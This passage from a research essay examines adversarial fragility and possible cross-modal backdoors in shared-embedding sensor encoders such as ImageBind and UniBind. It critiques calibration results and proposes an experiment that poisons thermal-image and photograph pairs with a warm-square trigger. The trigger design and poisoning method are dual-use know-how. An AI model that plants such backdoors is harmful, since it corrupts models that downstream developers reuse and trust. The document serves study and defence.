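Sensor encoders in a shared space are also fragile even without a backdoor. The table gives the accuracy that Liao and colleagues measured on clean inputs and on inputs altered to cause errors. The alterations were limited to 2 on the usual scale of 0 to 255. A dash marks data that an encoder doesn't accept.

| Encoders | Images | Thermal images | Audio | Point clouds |
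|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageBind | 73.1% → 3.0% | 80.0% → 17.5% | 57.1% → 6.9% | – |
| LanguageBind | 75.4% → 7.0% | 80.3% → 21.3% | 94.7% → 10.9% | – |
| UniBind | 82.9% → 4.0% | 72.9% → 8.9% | 70.6% → 7.7% | 71.8% → 0.0% |

Liao and colleagues conclude that data other than images and video are especially vulnerable. Their figures support this for point clouds, but all three models lost a larger share of their accuracy on images than on thermal images or audio. The tasks differ too much for a strict ranking. The thermal test has only two classes, so guessing is right about half the time, whereas the image test has 1,000. A change of 2 out of 255 also means something different for a photograph than for the coordinates of a point.

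Calibration trains a small network behind each frozen encoder and seems to recover much of the lost accuracy. The table shows the results for UniBind with the version of calibration that trains on class labels.

| Modality | Clean, before | Clean, after | Limit 2, after | Limit 8, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 82.9% | 63.8% | 9.3% | 4.7% |
| Audio | 70.6% | 40.1% | 35.4% | 48.3% |
| Thermal images | 72.9% | 74.5% | 93.0% | 98.6% |
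| Point clouds | 71.8% | 31.0% | 53.4% | 61.5% |

The results for thermal images and point clouds can't be worst-case accuracies. An attacker can leave an input unchanged, so accuracy under the strongest attack can't exceed clean accuracy. It also can't rise with the limit on changes, because a higher limit permits every change that a lower one does. The tests most likely used changes computed against the original encoder rather than the calibrated one. In a task with two classes, the small network could learn to treat this kind of noise as a sign that the other class is correct.

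Another version, trained on pairs of clean and altered inputs, gives more plausible results. At a limit of 2, accuracy rose from 4.0% to 14.5% for images, from 7.7% to 18.6% for audio and from 8.9% to 42.3% for thermal images. Clean accuracy hardly changed for images, fell to 63.5% for audio and rose to 83.5% for thermal images. An adaptive attack on the calibrated model might reduce these gains too.

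With encoders this fragile, success with steered thermal images would be weak evidence of a backdoor, as it was with steered inputs on PandaGPT.

### The untested case

Published backdoors for other sensors mostly attack models trained for one task. *Physical Backdoor* (2024) targets an object detector for thermal cameras. Its triggers must differ in temperature from the object they are on, because colour patterns appear only as shades of grey. *Dynamic Black-box Backdoor Attacks on IoT Sensory Data* (Chathoth and Lee, 2025) attacks classifiers that recognise a person's activity or gait from motion sensors. *CLIP-guided Diffusion Model for Backdoor Generation in Sensor-based Human Activity Recognition* (Briston, Kosyk and Kuniyih, 2026) also attacks an activity classifier. It uses CLIP to guide a generator of motion data, but the classifier itself has no shared embedding space.

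Similarly, earlier attacks on point clouds mainly target classifiers, according to *Information Blackhole* (2026), whose own attack targets a model that reconstructs 3D shapes. *Safety in Embodied AI*, which draws on more than 500 papers, lists the fragility of multimodal fusion as an overlooked problem.

No one appears to have published an experiment that plants a backdoor through depth, thermal or motion data in a shared contrastive space, and none of the attacks above uses radar. The claim that such a backdoor could spread is still an inference from other kinds of data.

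ImageBind's frozen image and text encoders limit what such a backdoor could do. False pairs of thermal images and photographs could change only the thermal encoder, which no other sensor uses. A triggered thermal image might then match the wrong text or photograph, so the effect could cross modalities. But sounds and depth maps would keep the vectors they had before the poisoning. In an application that compares vectors directly, no sound could trigger the thermal backdoor. An attacker could compute a sound that matches the same target, but it would work equally well with a clean thermal encoder.

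The same reasoning applies to ULIP, a model for 3D shapes. Its developers trained a new point-cloud encoder to align with CLIP's frozen image and text encoders, according to *Foundational Models for 3D Point Clouds* (2025).

A backdoor planted through one modality can be activated from another only if the poisoning changed a component that processes both. In PandaGPT this component was the connector, although poisoning it added almost nothing to the success of steered sounds. It could also be an encoder with shared layers, like those in one version of AION, where poisoned LiDAR data could change how the model processes camera images.

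An experiment could test both designs with thermal images and depth maps. Researchers would train one model with separate encoders and another in which the two sensors share most layers, with frozen CLIP encoders as the anchor in both. They would add a small warm square to some thermal images and pair those images with photographs of buses. For comparison, they would also train both models on clean data, and on data with the same number of false pairs but no square. Wang and colleagues' *Under the Skin* would call thermal images the injection modality and depth maps the infection modality.

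| Test | What it would measure |
|---|---|
| Classify thermal images with the square using text prompts | Whether the effect reaches text that was never paired with thermal images |
| Search photographs using thermal images with the square | Whether the effect reaches the images used as the anchor |
| Classify depth maps with a raised square of the same size | Whether one fixed trigger works through a second sensor |
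| Steer depth maps towards "bus" in the clean and poisoned models | How much the backdoor adds to an ordinary adversarial example |
| Replace the thermal encoder or the shared layers with clean copies | Which component carries the backdoor |
| Train a classifier on clean thermal images behind the poisoned encoder | Whether a developer who reuses the encoder inherits the backdoor |

With 1,000 test inputs, sampling error would be at most about 3 percentage points either way. Training runs also vary, so the researchers would need several models of each kind. They should repeat the first test with a real hand warmer, because a digital square may not look like anything a thermal camera records.

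With separate encoders, the depth maps must give the same results in the clean and poisoned models, so that design is a useful check on the experiment. The outcome is unknown when the encoders share layers. If a raised square in a depth map produced "bus" far more often in the poisoned model than in either comparison model, it would show that a fixed trigger can cross from one sensor to another without the attacker computing a new input each time.
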